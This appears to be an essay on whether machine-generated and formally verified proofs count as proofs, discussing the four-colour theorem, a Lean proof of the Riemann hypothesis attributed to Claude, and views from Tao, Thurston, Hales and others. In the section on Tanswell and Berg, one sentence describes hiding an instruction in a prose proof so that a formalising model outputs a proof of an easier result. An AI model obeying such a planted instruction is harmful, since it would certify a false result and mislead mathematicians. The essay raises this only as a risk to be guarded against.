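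Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker objected from the opposite direction, also in 1980. They granted that trusting a calculation is partly empirical, but said that this has always been so, because a traditional proof containing a long calculation relies on somebody having calculated correctly. Descartes and Hume had raised similar concerns long before computers, about proofs that one person could read in an evening. In the *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, Descartes worried that a reader at the end of a long chain of deductions has to rely on memory for the beginning, and he recommended going through the chain repeatedly until the reader hardly needed memory. Hume wrote in the *Treatise of Human Nature* that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows each time he goes over it, grows further when his friends approve, and is greatest when the learned world applauds.

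If Descartes and Hume were right, the four-colour theorem can't have been the first theorem that people knew partly through experience. Tymoczko can still argue that the difference is one of degree, but his four conclusions need a stronger claim. Dag Prawitz took a middle position, agreeing that people know the four-colour theorem only a posteriori but saying that a computer's report can be more trustworthy than a person's. Ted Swart, who had been close to a proof of his own, noted that proofs by cases range continuously from those a person can do mentally to those that need a machine. It is hard to say where in that range a proof would become an experiment.

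The word "experiment" also blurs the distinction mathematicians draw between numerical evidence and proof. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, accepts that people have to take some huge computer proofs partly on faith, but denies that this makes mathematics empirical. Computers had checked the Riemann hypothesis numerically for decades, with every result in its favour, and nobody took that as a proof. If running a program were simply an experiment, these checks should have had the same standing as the four-colour calculations.

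The most serious problem with Tymoczko's argument is that he uses "survey" in two senses. Secco and Pereira show that it sometimes means taking in a proof at a glance and sometimes verifying it step by step. They borrow O. Bradley Bassler's distinction between local and global surveyability. A proof is locally surveyable if a person can carry out all the steps, and globally surveyable if she can grasp why those steps are enough to prove the theorem. The four-colour proof is globally but not locally surveyable, since mathematicians knew exactly why an unavoidable list of reducible configurations would prove the theorem and what each hour of computing was for.

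The four-colour theorem is a weaker precedent for the Riemann hypothesis than it looks, because in 1976 people designed the strategy and left the routine checking to a computer. In the Riemann proof, people could follow neither the plan nor the details of the central arithmetic bound. Someone who accepts the four-colour proof because its plan is clear hasn't yet been given a reason to accept the Riemann proof.

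### Reasons that don't depend on anyone's word

The best recent case for intelligibility is De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after the announcement of the Riemann proof. It hardly uses Tymoczko's premises and begins with what a proof gives the person who has it, which is a reason other than testimony to believe the theorem. With a proof, any mathematician could in principle check the result for herself, without trusting anyone. She can do this only if she can grasp the argument and others can pass it on to her. A proof therefore has to be intelligible and shareable to justify belief.

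Their title gives the verdict on Alpöge and Claude's result, and the editors add in their introduction to the article that the AI proofs have given people no insight or understanding.

De Toffoli and Duede describe ordinary proofs as full of gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes. The standard explanation for why such proofs work anyway is that somebody could convert them into formal proofs. That makes the readable proof look like a sketch of the real, formal one. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that, now that AI produces formal proofs in bulk, mathematicians may find that such proofs were never quite what they wanted.

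This is a persuasive account of what people want from proofs, but the argument that the Lean code isn't a proof has a gap, because a reason can be independent of other people's word without being intelligible. Somebody who distrusts Anthropic, Alpöge and the Lean community could download the files, write her own kernel and run it. She would be trusting her computer and her own programming, but no mathematician's word. Tyler Burge argued in 1998 that relying on a computer can be as legitimate as relying on another person. Most people who now believe the Riemann hypothesis haven't checked the proof this way. They rely on the testimony of the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which, Landymore reports, declared "full confidence" in the proof.

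A good answer for De Toffoli and Duede is that the woman with her own kernel knows that a proof exists but doesn't have the reasons it contains. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran calls what is missing transferability. A proof is transferable if a relevant expert would become convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps, whereas she became convinced by considering a program's output.

But most mathematicians are in her position with Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody thinks Wiles failed to prove it. The difference must be that some people do have Wiles's reasons. So the requirement is only that somebody understands the proof. This is much weaker than requiring that any mathematician could check it alone, and it means that something can become a proof over time. If a number theorist masters the arithmetic bound next spring, Claude's code will become a proof even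 though the code hasn't changed. De Toffoli and Duede could avoid this by saying that the number theorist's written account would be the first real proof, and that the code was only a very good reason to look for one. That position is consistent, but few mathematicians would describe the events that way.

### Whether a language model's proof can ever justify a theorem

In 2025, a year before the Riemann proof, Tanswell and Berg made a more radical argument in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. They argued that proofs from large language models, such as Claude, can never give properly mathematical justification, no matter how reliable the models become.

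Tanswell and Berg give a good example of why reliability might not be enough. The Miller–Rabin test uses randomly chosen numbers to check quickly whether a large number is prime. In each round, a number that isn't prime has at most a one in four chance of passing, so its chance of passing fifty rounds is below one in 10³⁰. No journal article is nearly as reliable, but mathematicians don't count fifty passes as a proof that the number is prime. The test must therefore lack something other than reliability. Tanswell and Berg doubt that this is surveyability, since mathematicians accept some long human proofs that aren't surveyable.

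Tanswell and Berg's main argument comes from a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. An imaginary operation called "quus" gives the same answers as "plus" until the total passes some enormous number, larger than any anyone has used. Nobody could tell from past sums whether a calculator was adding or "quadding". A language model learns from finitely many examples, so it may have learned a concept that matches the human one in every case tested so far but differs in others. They imagine a model for which 2 + 2 is 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof, where it is 5.

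Defenders of this view acknowledge the obvious objection that people also learn from finitely many examples. They reply that humans share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows deviations in what they learn to be rare and easy to correct. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a language model, and its odd mistakes are evidence against such confidence. Trust in its output is therefore only probabilistic, as with the Miller–Rabin primality test.

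That is a sensible warning against taking a model's word for something, but a proof can be checked without trusting the model. Tanswell and Berg allow that "a proof is a proof", wherever it came from, if people can check it in the traditional way, but they don't think people can do this for long proofs. A human checker has to stay alert for errors that become rarer as the models improve, and people are bad at that. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for this arrangement, in which the machine does the thinking and the person supports it. A referee reading a colleague's proof knows where people tend to slip and can skim the rest. A language model can go wrong anywhere, even in a routine phrase that no competent mathematician would get wrong, and its fluent prose hides the mistake.

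*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares human and AI proofs of the propositions in Euclid's *Elements* by which earlier results each proof cites. The AI proofs resembled one another nearly twice as much as they resembled the human ones. This supports the claim that habits formed on human proofs may not carry over to AI proofs. It gives less support to the claim that models behave arbitrarily, because the pattern held across repeated runs and different models, and readers could learn a stable style. The comparison doesn't cover mistakes, so it can't show whether they are predictable.

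The kernel of a proof assistant makes a bigger difference, since Lean would reject 2 + 2 = 5 if a model wrote it on line 1,389. Tanswell and Berg reply that a language model first has to translate the prose proof into formal language, and that it may translate badly. A verdict of "invalid" could result from a translation error alone. A verdict of "valid" could apply to something trivial, or to a proof with an extra assumption. Somebody could even cheat by hiding an instruction in the prose for the model to output a proof of an easier result. A person would have to check the formal proof for all of these problems, which would make her a reverse centaur again.

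This reply works well against the arrangement they had in mind, in which a mathematician submits prose and receives a certificate for it, but less well against the Riemann proof, which has no published prose original for the code to match. People need to check only the formal statement and the axioms, which fit on a few pages. The rest may be full of alien concepts, but every step follows by a rule that people chose.

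Passing the Miller–Rabin test fifty times is reliable evidence that a number is prime, but it doesn't give a derivation of that claim from the axioms, as a Lean proof does. The example therefore shows that a proof has to be more than reliable evidence. It doesn't show that a proof has to be intelligible, because the lack of a derivation explains equally well why the test result isn't a proof.

### Checkable by one person, in principle

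Most versions of the view hold that one person must be able, in principle, to check a proof alone. Whether this rules out machine proofs depends on how far "in principle" extends beyond what a person could check in practice.

Suppose a reader of the Riemann code checks a line a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. The original 17.5 million lines would take her about 146 years, Luke Sernau's readable edition four years, and the compact edition less than eight months. If "in principle" means "within a working life", the theorem went from having no proof on 20 November to having one on the 25th. A minute a line is far too fast, since one line can call a tactic that generates hundreds of smaller steps, but a slower pace would only change the date on which the theorem gained a proof.

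The length of a formal proof depends partly on how its code was written. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, measured how far formal proofs use the shortcuts that logic allows, such as lemmas. Human-written proofs in Mathlib achieved 73 per cent of the compression available to them, while AI-written proofs achieved 31 per cent. A proof too long to read in a lifetime may therefore be reducible to a much shorter one, and it would be strange if poor editing disqualified it as a proof.

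One could instead imagine a reader with unlimited time and patience. She could check any finite formal proof, including the 65 million clauses about the chessboard, so this standard would accept every machine proof. Tanswell and Berg encounter the same problem when they ask whether the four-colour proof is transferable. Written out in full, it is a self-contained argument that would convince anyone who went through all of it, but nobody can. They jokingly suggest that people might have the patience to check its 1,482 configurations, which seems optimistic when a hard one takes five years.

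The view needs a limit that separates human proofs from machine-generated ones, but no intermediate setting does this. A limit strict enough to exclude the four-colour calculations also excludes some of the longest proofs by human mathematicians. Loosening it to admit those proofs would also admit a good deal of machine output.

The view is stronger when it does not depend on a proof's length. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) contrasts a 166-page machine proof that nobody is known to have read in full with proofs that are "not merely unread but unreadable", because their structure is too alien and tangled for anyone to fathom in one lifetime. Someone with a free year could read the 166 pages, but extra time might not help with an unreadable proof, since she could verify line after line and still have no idea what any of it was for. De Toffoli and Duede require that experts be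 able to grasp a proof's ideas and pass them on. This requirement excludes unreadable proofs, and at the start of December 2026 it excluded the arithmetic core of the Riemann proof. It admits the proof of the four-colour theorem, at least for readers who are content to know the plan and leave the 199,291 colourings to a machine.

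## The view that a reliable machine check is enough

Other mathematicians care more about whether a theorem is right than about whether anyone can follow its proof. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, writes that what matters to him is "the consistency of math and its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". He wrote this in October, a few weeks before the Riemann proof, as a statement of what he values rather than as a rule. The corresponding rule is that mathematicians may accept, cite and build on a theorem once somebody has reliably established that it is correct. By that standard they could accept the Riemann hypothesis on 21 November, when nobody could explain the proof.

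Hales has more reason than most to care about reliability. In 1998 he announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof used a computer to check a large number of cases. According to Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, twelve referees spent four years on it and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but couldn't check all the calculations. Hales and others then wrote a formal proof of some 500,000 lines, which took about 20 years of human work.

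Mathematicians need to be more than 99 per cent certain of each theorem, because they build new theorems on earlier ones. If a result depends on 70 earlier theorems, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 70 are right is about half. A single false theorem is also worse in mathematics than a single bad measurement is in physics, because anything follows logically from a contradiction. These are good reasons to want a very reliable check, but they don't show that a check is enough.

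Hales also declined to endorse the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, partly because it reserves authorship for people. According to Silicon Reckoner's *mathematics is not rational really*, Timothy Gowers shares this objection. He imagines an AI that finds its own problems, solves them and autoformalizes the solutions, leaving "no serious doubt about their correctness". No human would then have anything to take credit or responsibility for.

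### What a bare truth is good for

To use a theorem in another proof, a mathematician needs to know what it states and that it is true, but not why it is true.

In 1976, for example, Gary Miller found a fast way to test whether a number n is prime by comparing it with a list of smaller numbers, called bases. To prove that the test is always right, he had to assume the Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Eric Bach later showed that, on the same assumption, any n that isn't prime fails the test for some base no larger than 2(ln n)². For a 100-digit number, that means trying about 106,000 bases, which takes a computer seconds.

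The Miller–Rabin test, which Tanswell and Berg use as their example of reliable evidence that isn't a proof, is the same test with a few bases chosen at random. Passing it for fifty random bases is still only evidence that n is prime. But Alpöge and Claude have proved the assumption that Miller and Bach needed, so passing for every base up to Bach's limit now proves that n is prime. The practical gain is small, because mathematicians already had other ways to prove that a number is prime. But the gain comes entirely from knowing that the theorem is true, and nobody had to understand Claude's code for that.

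In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the Riemann hypothesis holds, the standard estimate for the number of primes up to x is off by less than √x · ln x / (8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. Nobody has counted the primes up to 10⁴⁰, but the estimate is about 1.1 × 10³⁸. A proof of the hypothesis would guarantee that the error is below 3.7 × 10²⁰, so roughly the first seventeen digits of the estimate would be right.

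Just knowing that a theorem is true helps only with results that assumed exactly that theorem, though. The decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857…, repeats every six digits, the longest cycle possible for a denominator of 7. Emil Artin's conjecture implies that infinitely many primes, used as denominators, also give the longest cycle possible. Christopher Hooley proved this in 1967 by assuming the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions, which the new theorems don't cover. To extend Claude's proof to that family, a person or an AI system has to work with the ideas in it.

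### A counterexample that nobody had to understand

Refuting a conjecture is useful in a simpler way, because people can stop trying to prove it. The Jacobian conjecture had been open in its modern form since 1939, and the Fields medallist Stephen Smale put it on his 1998 list of 18 problems for the coming century.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which send each point (x, y, z) to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in x, y and z. A map's Jacobian determinant, calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Where it isn't zero, points very close together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse, so no two points land on the same spot, however far apart they are. In one dimension this is easy to prove, because a polynomial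 whose derivative is a non-zero constant is a sloping straight line.

On 20 July 2026 Alpöge posted a map that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this. For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The coordinates of its image are then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0 and 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Checking the determinant takes longer but requires only differentiation and careful algebra.

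The map was harder to find than to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) considers a brute-force search highly unlikely to succeed. The Jacobian determinant of such a map could have degree 18, so all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients would have to vanish, and each of the three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust.

Mathematicians accepted the counterexample almost at once. Lean code that checks it appeared the same day, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified it the next day in Isabelle, another proof assistant, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026). They also obtained a counterexample in every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case is still open. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026)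 reports that Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one could check the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story".

An explanation soon followed, which Tao wrote up on 21 July. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic factors as L₁L₂L₃, so it arises as L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, or L₃ times L₁L₂. These three products correspond to the three points that land in the same place. As long as the linear and quadratic factors have no root in common, a small change can't turn one of these products into another, which is why nearby points stay apart. Tao then had to show that a suitable collection of these linear-quadratic pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He did so by calculation, and he says he has no completely satisfactory geometric reason why it works.

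So nobody needed the explanation to give up the conjecture. This counts against the view that a proof must be explanatory before mathematicians accept it. It gives less support to the wider claim that a machine check is enough, because this check is surveyable and a good student could do it on paper. De Toffoli and Duede could accept the counterexample without changing their minds about the Riemann proof.

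The mathematician Andrew Blumberg wasn't impressed by the result, and asked whether anyone would care if Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet reading "Cancer can be cured". People want to learn something from an answer, he said. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues the opposite, that nobody would turn down a quick cancer cure from an AI so that researchers could have the experience of looking for one. But Juhász's AI provides the cure itself, and he has in mind proofs that people can read, whereas people would learn from Blumberg's tablet only that a cure exists. The Riemann theorem falls between the two cases. Its central bound comes with no more explanation of why it holds than the tablet does, but people could use the theorem the same day.

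### What somebody still has to understand

Konstantine Arkoudas and Selmer Bringsjord made the philosophical case for machine checking in 2007, using Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem as their example. They separate searching for a proof from checking it. The search software can be as complicated as necessary, because people have to trust only the checker, a small program that stays the same from proof to proof.

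With a reliable machine check, people still have to understand the formal statement and the checker, but nobody has to understand the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, this leaves much less to understand, because the claim takes up only two of the 175,187 files, and experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities also wrote a separate file containing only the formal statement, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.

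Formal statements need careful checking. Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his Xena blog. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, stating that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this quickly. Buzzard also found that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October came with code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily have thought so. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that a machine check also doesn't necessarily show that the written argument published alongside the code is correct.

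Some statements are far longer than two lines. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 "sporadic" ones that fit no general pattern. The company Axiom has a formal proof of it, in which the statement alone requires about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He says the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a mistake in the list would make the theorem false. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

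At forty lines to a page, 5,600 lines is 140 pages. A specialist could read that in a couple of weeks, which is far less work than reading the proof, but somebody has to do it. Arkoudas and Bringsjord argue that a person can know a proposition even if it is too long to take in, by thinking of it as "the proposition established by the proof I just checked". That may be a kind of knowledge, but the person couldn't do much with it.

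After a bug in a proof checker let through a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture in July 2026, Joachim Breitner of the Lean Focused Research Organization set out to build a checker that comes with a proof of its own soundness. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) describes how volunteers checking the Riemann proof turned to this checker, con-leche, which he had only just finished. Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof under Breitner's supervision. The soundness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built out of sets, so con-leche can never accept a proof of 0 = 1 unless set theory is inconsistent or something goes wrong when the program runs.

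Lean's official kernel checked the proof that con-leche is sound, so the proof offers limited reassurance to anyone who doubts that kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, doesn't call con-leche infallible, since the compiler that turns it into a running program could have bugs. For that reason, Breitner also made a version in a different programming language, which is unlikely to have the same bug. People can now choose among 36 checkers for Lean.

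Relying on Lean also means accepting its axioms. Lean's logic is slightly stronger than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. In *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, Bresolin and Mamino (2026) compare the two on a large class of statements, those about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. They show that Lean can prove exactly the statements of this kind that ZFC can prove if it also assumes infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinities so large that ZFC alone can't show they exist. Most mathematicians would accept this assumption without much worry, but a person who relies on Lean should know that she is making it.

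### Whether a machine check is testimony

Critics of this view say that a mathematician who accepts a theorem because a machine has checked it doesn't have a reason why the theorem is true. She is relying on testimony, and from a machine rather than a person.

Tyler Burge's 1998 paper contains the best-known reply. Burge starts with a mathematician who, halfway through a long proof, needs a lemma and remembers proving it yesterday. She uses it without first testing her memory. On Burge's account, she is relying on yesterday's reasoning, which memory merely preserves. She isn't inferring that the lemma is probably true because her memory is usually reliable, an inference that would make her knowledge empirical. She is entitled to rely on that earlier reasoning unless she has reason for doubt, such as having been half asleep at the time. Burge thinks that people may rely on other minds in much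 the same way, and on a computer that carries out reasoning for them.

He had Appel and Haken's program in mind, and relying on a language model is much stranger. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey therefore limit the argument to programs whose workings people understand. Appel and Haken could have said at any moment which configuration their computer was testing, and how. If a neural network with a perfect record had instead checked and passed every configuration, that would be good evidence for the four-colour theorem, but only because of the network's track record.

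If the network writes out a formal proof, however, an ordinary checker can go through it. A person could then say, for example, that the checker is confirming that step 15,435 follows from two earlier steps by a familiar rule. Duede and Davey conclude that people can know a theorem this way even if nobody understands how the AI found the proof or could ever read the proof itself. Duede later co-wrote the article calling the Riemann proof an empty triumph. The two positions are consistent only if the complaint about the Riemann proof is that people don't understand its reasoning, not that they don't know the theorem.

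Arkoudas and Bringsjord agree with Burge about computers, but they find implausible on its face his claim that one can learn mathematics a priori from another person's word. Johansen and Misfeldt, in *Computers as a source of a posteriori knowledge in mathematics*, also reject the a priori defence of computer proofs. For Hales's purposes, though, it hardly matters whether the knowledge is a priori. Physicists' knowledge is a posteriori, and engineers build bridges with it. If people need a theorem to be dependable, they should ask how reliable the check is.

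The objection does apply to people who rely on someone else's report of a successful run instead of running a checker themselves. But anyone with a large enough computer can easily repeat the run. Rubinstein compiled all 175,187 files on his university's servers and had a second, independently written kernel check the 1,484,729 definitions and results that the theorems depend on. The kernel found no errors, and he published his scripts so that others could do the same.

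An outside check requires a large enough computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for anything until he had seen the code compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. An outside check run on the claimant's hardware is less independent than one would like. Shorter proofs should help. According to de Moura, con-leche checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight threads, so once the 76,000-line edition of the Riemann proof has been compiled, a sceptic could probably check it on a decent desktop computer.

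## The view that understanding is the goal of mathematics but not the test of truth

A sceptic who has run her own checker on the Riemann proof knows the theorem is true, but she may still feel she hasn't got what she wanted. The topologist William Thurston thought this was common among people who get answers from computers. His *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) describes beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they have no use for the list, because they really wanted to understand something. He thought mathematicians also want understanding, and that they succeed when people come to think more clearly about mathematics, not by filling a quota of theorems.

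Thurston thought the dispute over the four-colour theorem had little to do with doubts about the proof, and came from people's wish to understand a proof as well as to know the result. Tymoczko had taken the use of a computer as a sign that the meaning of "proof" had changed. Thurston did not question that the theorem was proved, and many mathematicians now take the same position on machine proofs. They accept that the theorem is proved but think mathematicians still have work to do to understand the proof.

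### True theorems that emptied a field

The best evidence in Thurston's essay comes from his early career. As a graduate student he worked on foliations, ways of slicing a space into layers like the pages of a closed book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems and published the most important ones. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were leaving the subject and advising each other not to go into it. Some told Thurston, as a compliment, that he was killing the field.

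He didn't think the interesting questions had run out. He blamed his papers, which relied on background that few readers shared. He also blamed his assumption that other people wanted answers to use in further work, when they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get some credit for theorems of their own.

When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he sent his course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Readers told him that the notes were beautiful and that their seminar had spent three weeks filling in the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture. The reverse was true of other parts.

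The story about foliations is one man's memory of a small field. It matters here because the theorems were true and a person had written the proofs, yet by his account they still did harm, since so few people could absorb them.

People often quote Thurston's essay without its context. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used his work as an example in a 1993 article criticising speculative mathematics, so he was partly defending himself, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out. Jaffe and Quinn replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* (1994) that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about extrapolating from his own experience to other people's needs. Hanna and Larvor object more generally, in *As Thurston Says?*, to using a famous person's remarks as evidence of what mathematicians think. They cite a survey in which 112 mathematicians rated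 the same short proof, from a book of especially elegant proofs, and split into three groups with quite different opinions of it. Most of them may well want understanding, but they won't necessarily agree on which proofs provide it.

### What a proof contains besides its theorem

In his 1999 paper *Why do we prove theorems?*, Yehuda Rav imagined PYTHIAGORA, an oracle that could answer mathematical questions, and gave a reason for wanting more than its answers. According to Weatherall and Wolfson's *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), Rav thought that such an oracle would be a utopia for formalists but would doom mathematics. Mathematicians invent methods and concepts while looking for proofs, and an oracle would give them much less reason to look. Rav concluded that proofs, rather than theorems, carry mathematical knowledge.

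One of his examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. To find such sums for 100, one can go through the numbers below 100 and strike out every n for which n or 100 − n is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. This leaves the pairs 11 + 89, 17 + 83, 29 + 71, 41 + 59 and 47 + 53. (The method misses 3 + 97 because it strikes out 3.) For very large numbers nobody can list what is left, so one has to estimate how many numbers remain. Around 1920 Viggo Brun found a way to do this. He showed that every large enough even number is the sum of two numbers with at most nine prime factors each, though he didn't prove the conjecture itself.

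Number theorists have used methods derived from Brun's sieve ever since, often on other problems. In 2013, Yitang Zhang used one to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. If PYTHIAGORA had answered "yes" or "no" when Goldbach raised the question in 1742, Brun would have had less reason to invent his method.

Unlike an oracle's answer, a formal proof contains its methods somewhere. In setting out Rav's argument, Weatherall and Wolfson say that automated theorem provers can't have new ideas. But Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea in the Riemann proof, the long chain of theta lifts. If Rav was right to value proofs for their methods, that idea may turn out to be worth more than the theorem. Anyone who shares his view therefore has good reason to welcome Claude's code and equally good reason to be dissatisfied with its present form.

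### Tao's five versions of the goal

Terence Tao made the most detailed recent case for this position in a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. The written version, *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), assumes without argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from their work.

Mathematicians want solved problems, but also new theories, well-trained students and a lasting community. In the past these goals advanced together. Solving a hard problem often required a new technique, which other people learned and which eventually reached the textbooks. Mathematicians could therefore count solved problems and trust that the rest would follow. Tao expects AI to break this link. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target, and AI companies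 have strong financial reasons to target solved problems because they are easy to advertise.

To show what the count leaves out, he starts with the goal "solve as many unsolved problems as possible" and revises it four times.

The original goal would reward wrong solutions. Every mathematician with a public email address receives these regularly, including many "proofs" of the Riemann hypothesis. Tao therefore adds that somebody must verify the solutions. Proof assistants can do this, but then a long verified proof would count as a complete success even if nobody understood it, including the people who had prompted the AI. He warned in August that a major result might soon have such a proof, and the Riemann hypothesis had one three months later.

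His third version requires the authors to communicate the result so that other mathematicians can understand it. AI systems write grammatical, tidy prose, but he finds that they often dwell on trivial steps and hurry past the new ones, or polish a text until the hard parts look as easy as the routine ones. In March, Klowden and Tao (2026) had called such proofs "odorless" in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. Experienced readers can often smell which parts of a human argument are crucial and which are routine. An odorless proof may pass every check and still give them very little sense of which parts matter.

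The fourth version adds that other mathematicians must digest the result and accept it. Authors can help, for instance by describing their false starts, but neither they nor their software can do it for others. Volunteer editors and referees currently do much of this work and get little credit for it.

Finally, Tao wants the result to become part of the standard theory of its field. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it to neighbouring results and give it "its right proof rather than its first proof". McKay's short 1959 proof did something like this for a theorem that Augustin-Louis Cauchy proved in 1845. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable, and adds that AI systems learned their mathematics from the material it produced.

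In Tao's account, the single goal has become a chain of five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, getting the community to accept it, and absorbing it into standard theory. By 2 December the Riemann proof had completed the first two, and Rubinstein's guide and Holtz's derivation had started on the write-up. Yet a number theory paper was already citing the theorem in November. Mathematicians can accept that a theorem is true, and use it, long before they can learn anything from its proof, which Tao's chain doesn't quite allow for.

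Tao's larger claim is that proofs, once scarce in mathematics, are becoming abundant. For example, *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (Hadari and Koberda, 2026) reports that OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 groups of problems in October. If AI speeds up the writing of proofs but people remain slow to absorb them, work piles up in between. Some proofs will wait for verification, some verified proofs for a readable write-up, some readable papers for a referee, and some published results for someone with time to work them into the theory. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". Lean relieves only the verification backlog. Tao would like mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for digesting one.

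### Proofs that their authors can't explain

Tao also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors should not publish a result unless they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. He adds that people should regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a proof assistant has verified it. Alpöge said that he hadn't mastered large parts of his own argument, so he probably could not have given such a talk in November.

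This comes very close to the view that a proof must be intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede require that experts be able to grasp a proof's ideas and pass them on. An expert-level talk is a good test of whether they can, so the two sides would probably have given Alpöge the same advice.

They differ over what he had achieved. De Toffoli and Duede put "proof" in quotation marks, whereas Tao describes formal verification as establishing that a proof is correct without relying on the author's reputation or diligence. Tao never suggests that a theorem with a verified proof might still be unproved.

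That makes "incomplete" an odd word. An incomplete proof normally has a step missing, like Rubinstein's draft with its thirteen unproved hypotheses, and the Lean code has no missing steps. It makes more sense to call the job incomplete, because three of the five stages remain. Hadari and Koberda put this more exactly when they write that once the Riemann proof had its certificate, mathematicians could give a public account of why they accepted the theorem, but explaining why the argument works and where else its ideas might lead was further mathematics. If Tao means the same, he holds the middle position, but if he means literally that the proof is incomplete, his view differs little from De Toffoli and Duede's.

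A proof can also meet one of his two standards but not the other. Suppose a number theorist who had no part in the Riemann proof learns it well enough to lecture on it. The proof is then no longer incomplete, because a human can explain it, but Alpöge may still be unable to give the talk. This could happen often, because the people who come to understand a machine proof needn't be the people who asked for it.

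### Credit for definitions and explanations

Thurston complained in 1994 that mathematicians put too much weight on credit for theorems. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, makes the same complaint using his own career as evidence. He thinks his second-best theorem is one in a preprint he never submitted to a journal. The proof took only a few pages, and even finding the exact statement was straightforward. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding definitions that made it easy to express.

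Other mathematicians later used those definitions in a 700-page book. But Bessis became known for another paper, in which he applied one of them to settle a classical problem. He calls the David who solved that problem a "social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions, whom he considers the better mathematician. Under the profession's unwritten rules, as he describes them, mathematicians get no points for definitions and lose points for exposition, and the best jobs go to whoever proved the hardest theorems.

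His subtitle is "How AI could destroy mathematics and barely touch it". If theorems become easy to produce, mathematicians lose what their profession pays them for, even though much of their work is something else. That is a fair warning about careers, but it is less reassuring about the remaining work, because the example shows only that definitions can be the hard part for a person. Nobody yet knows whether any of the definitions in Claude's 17 million lines are good.

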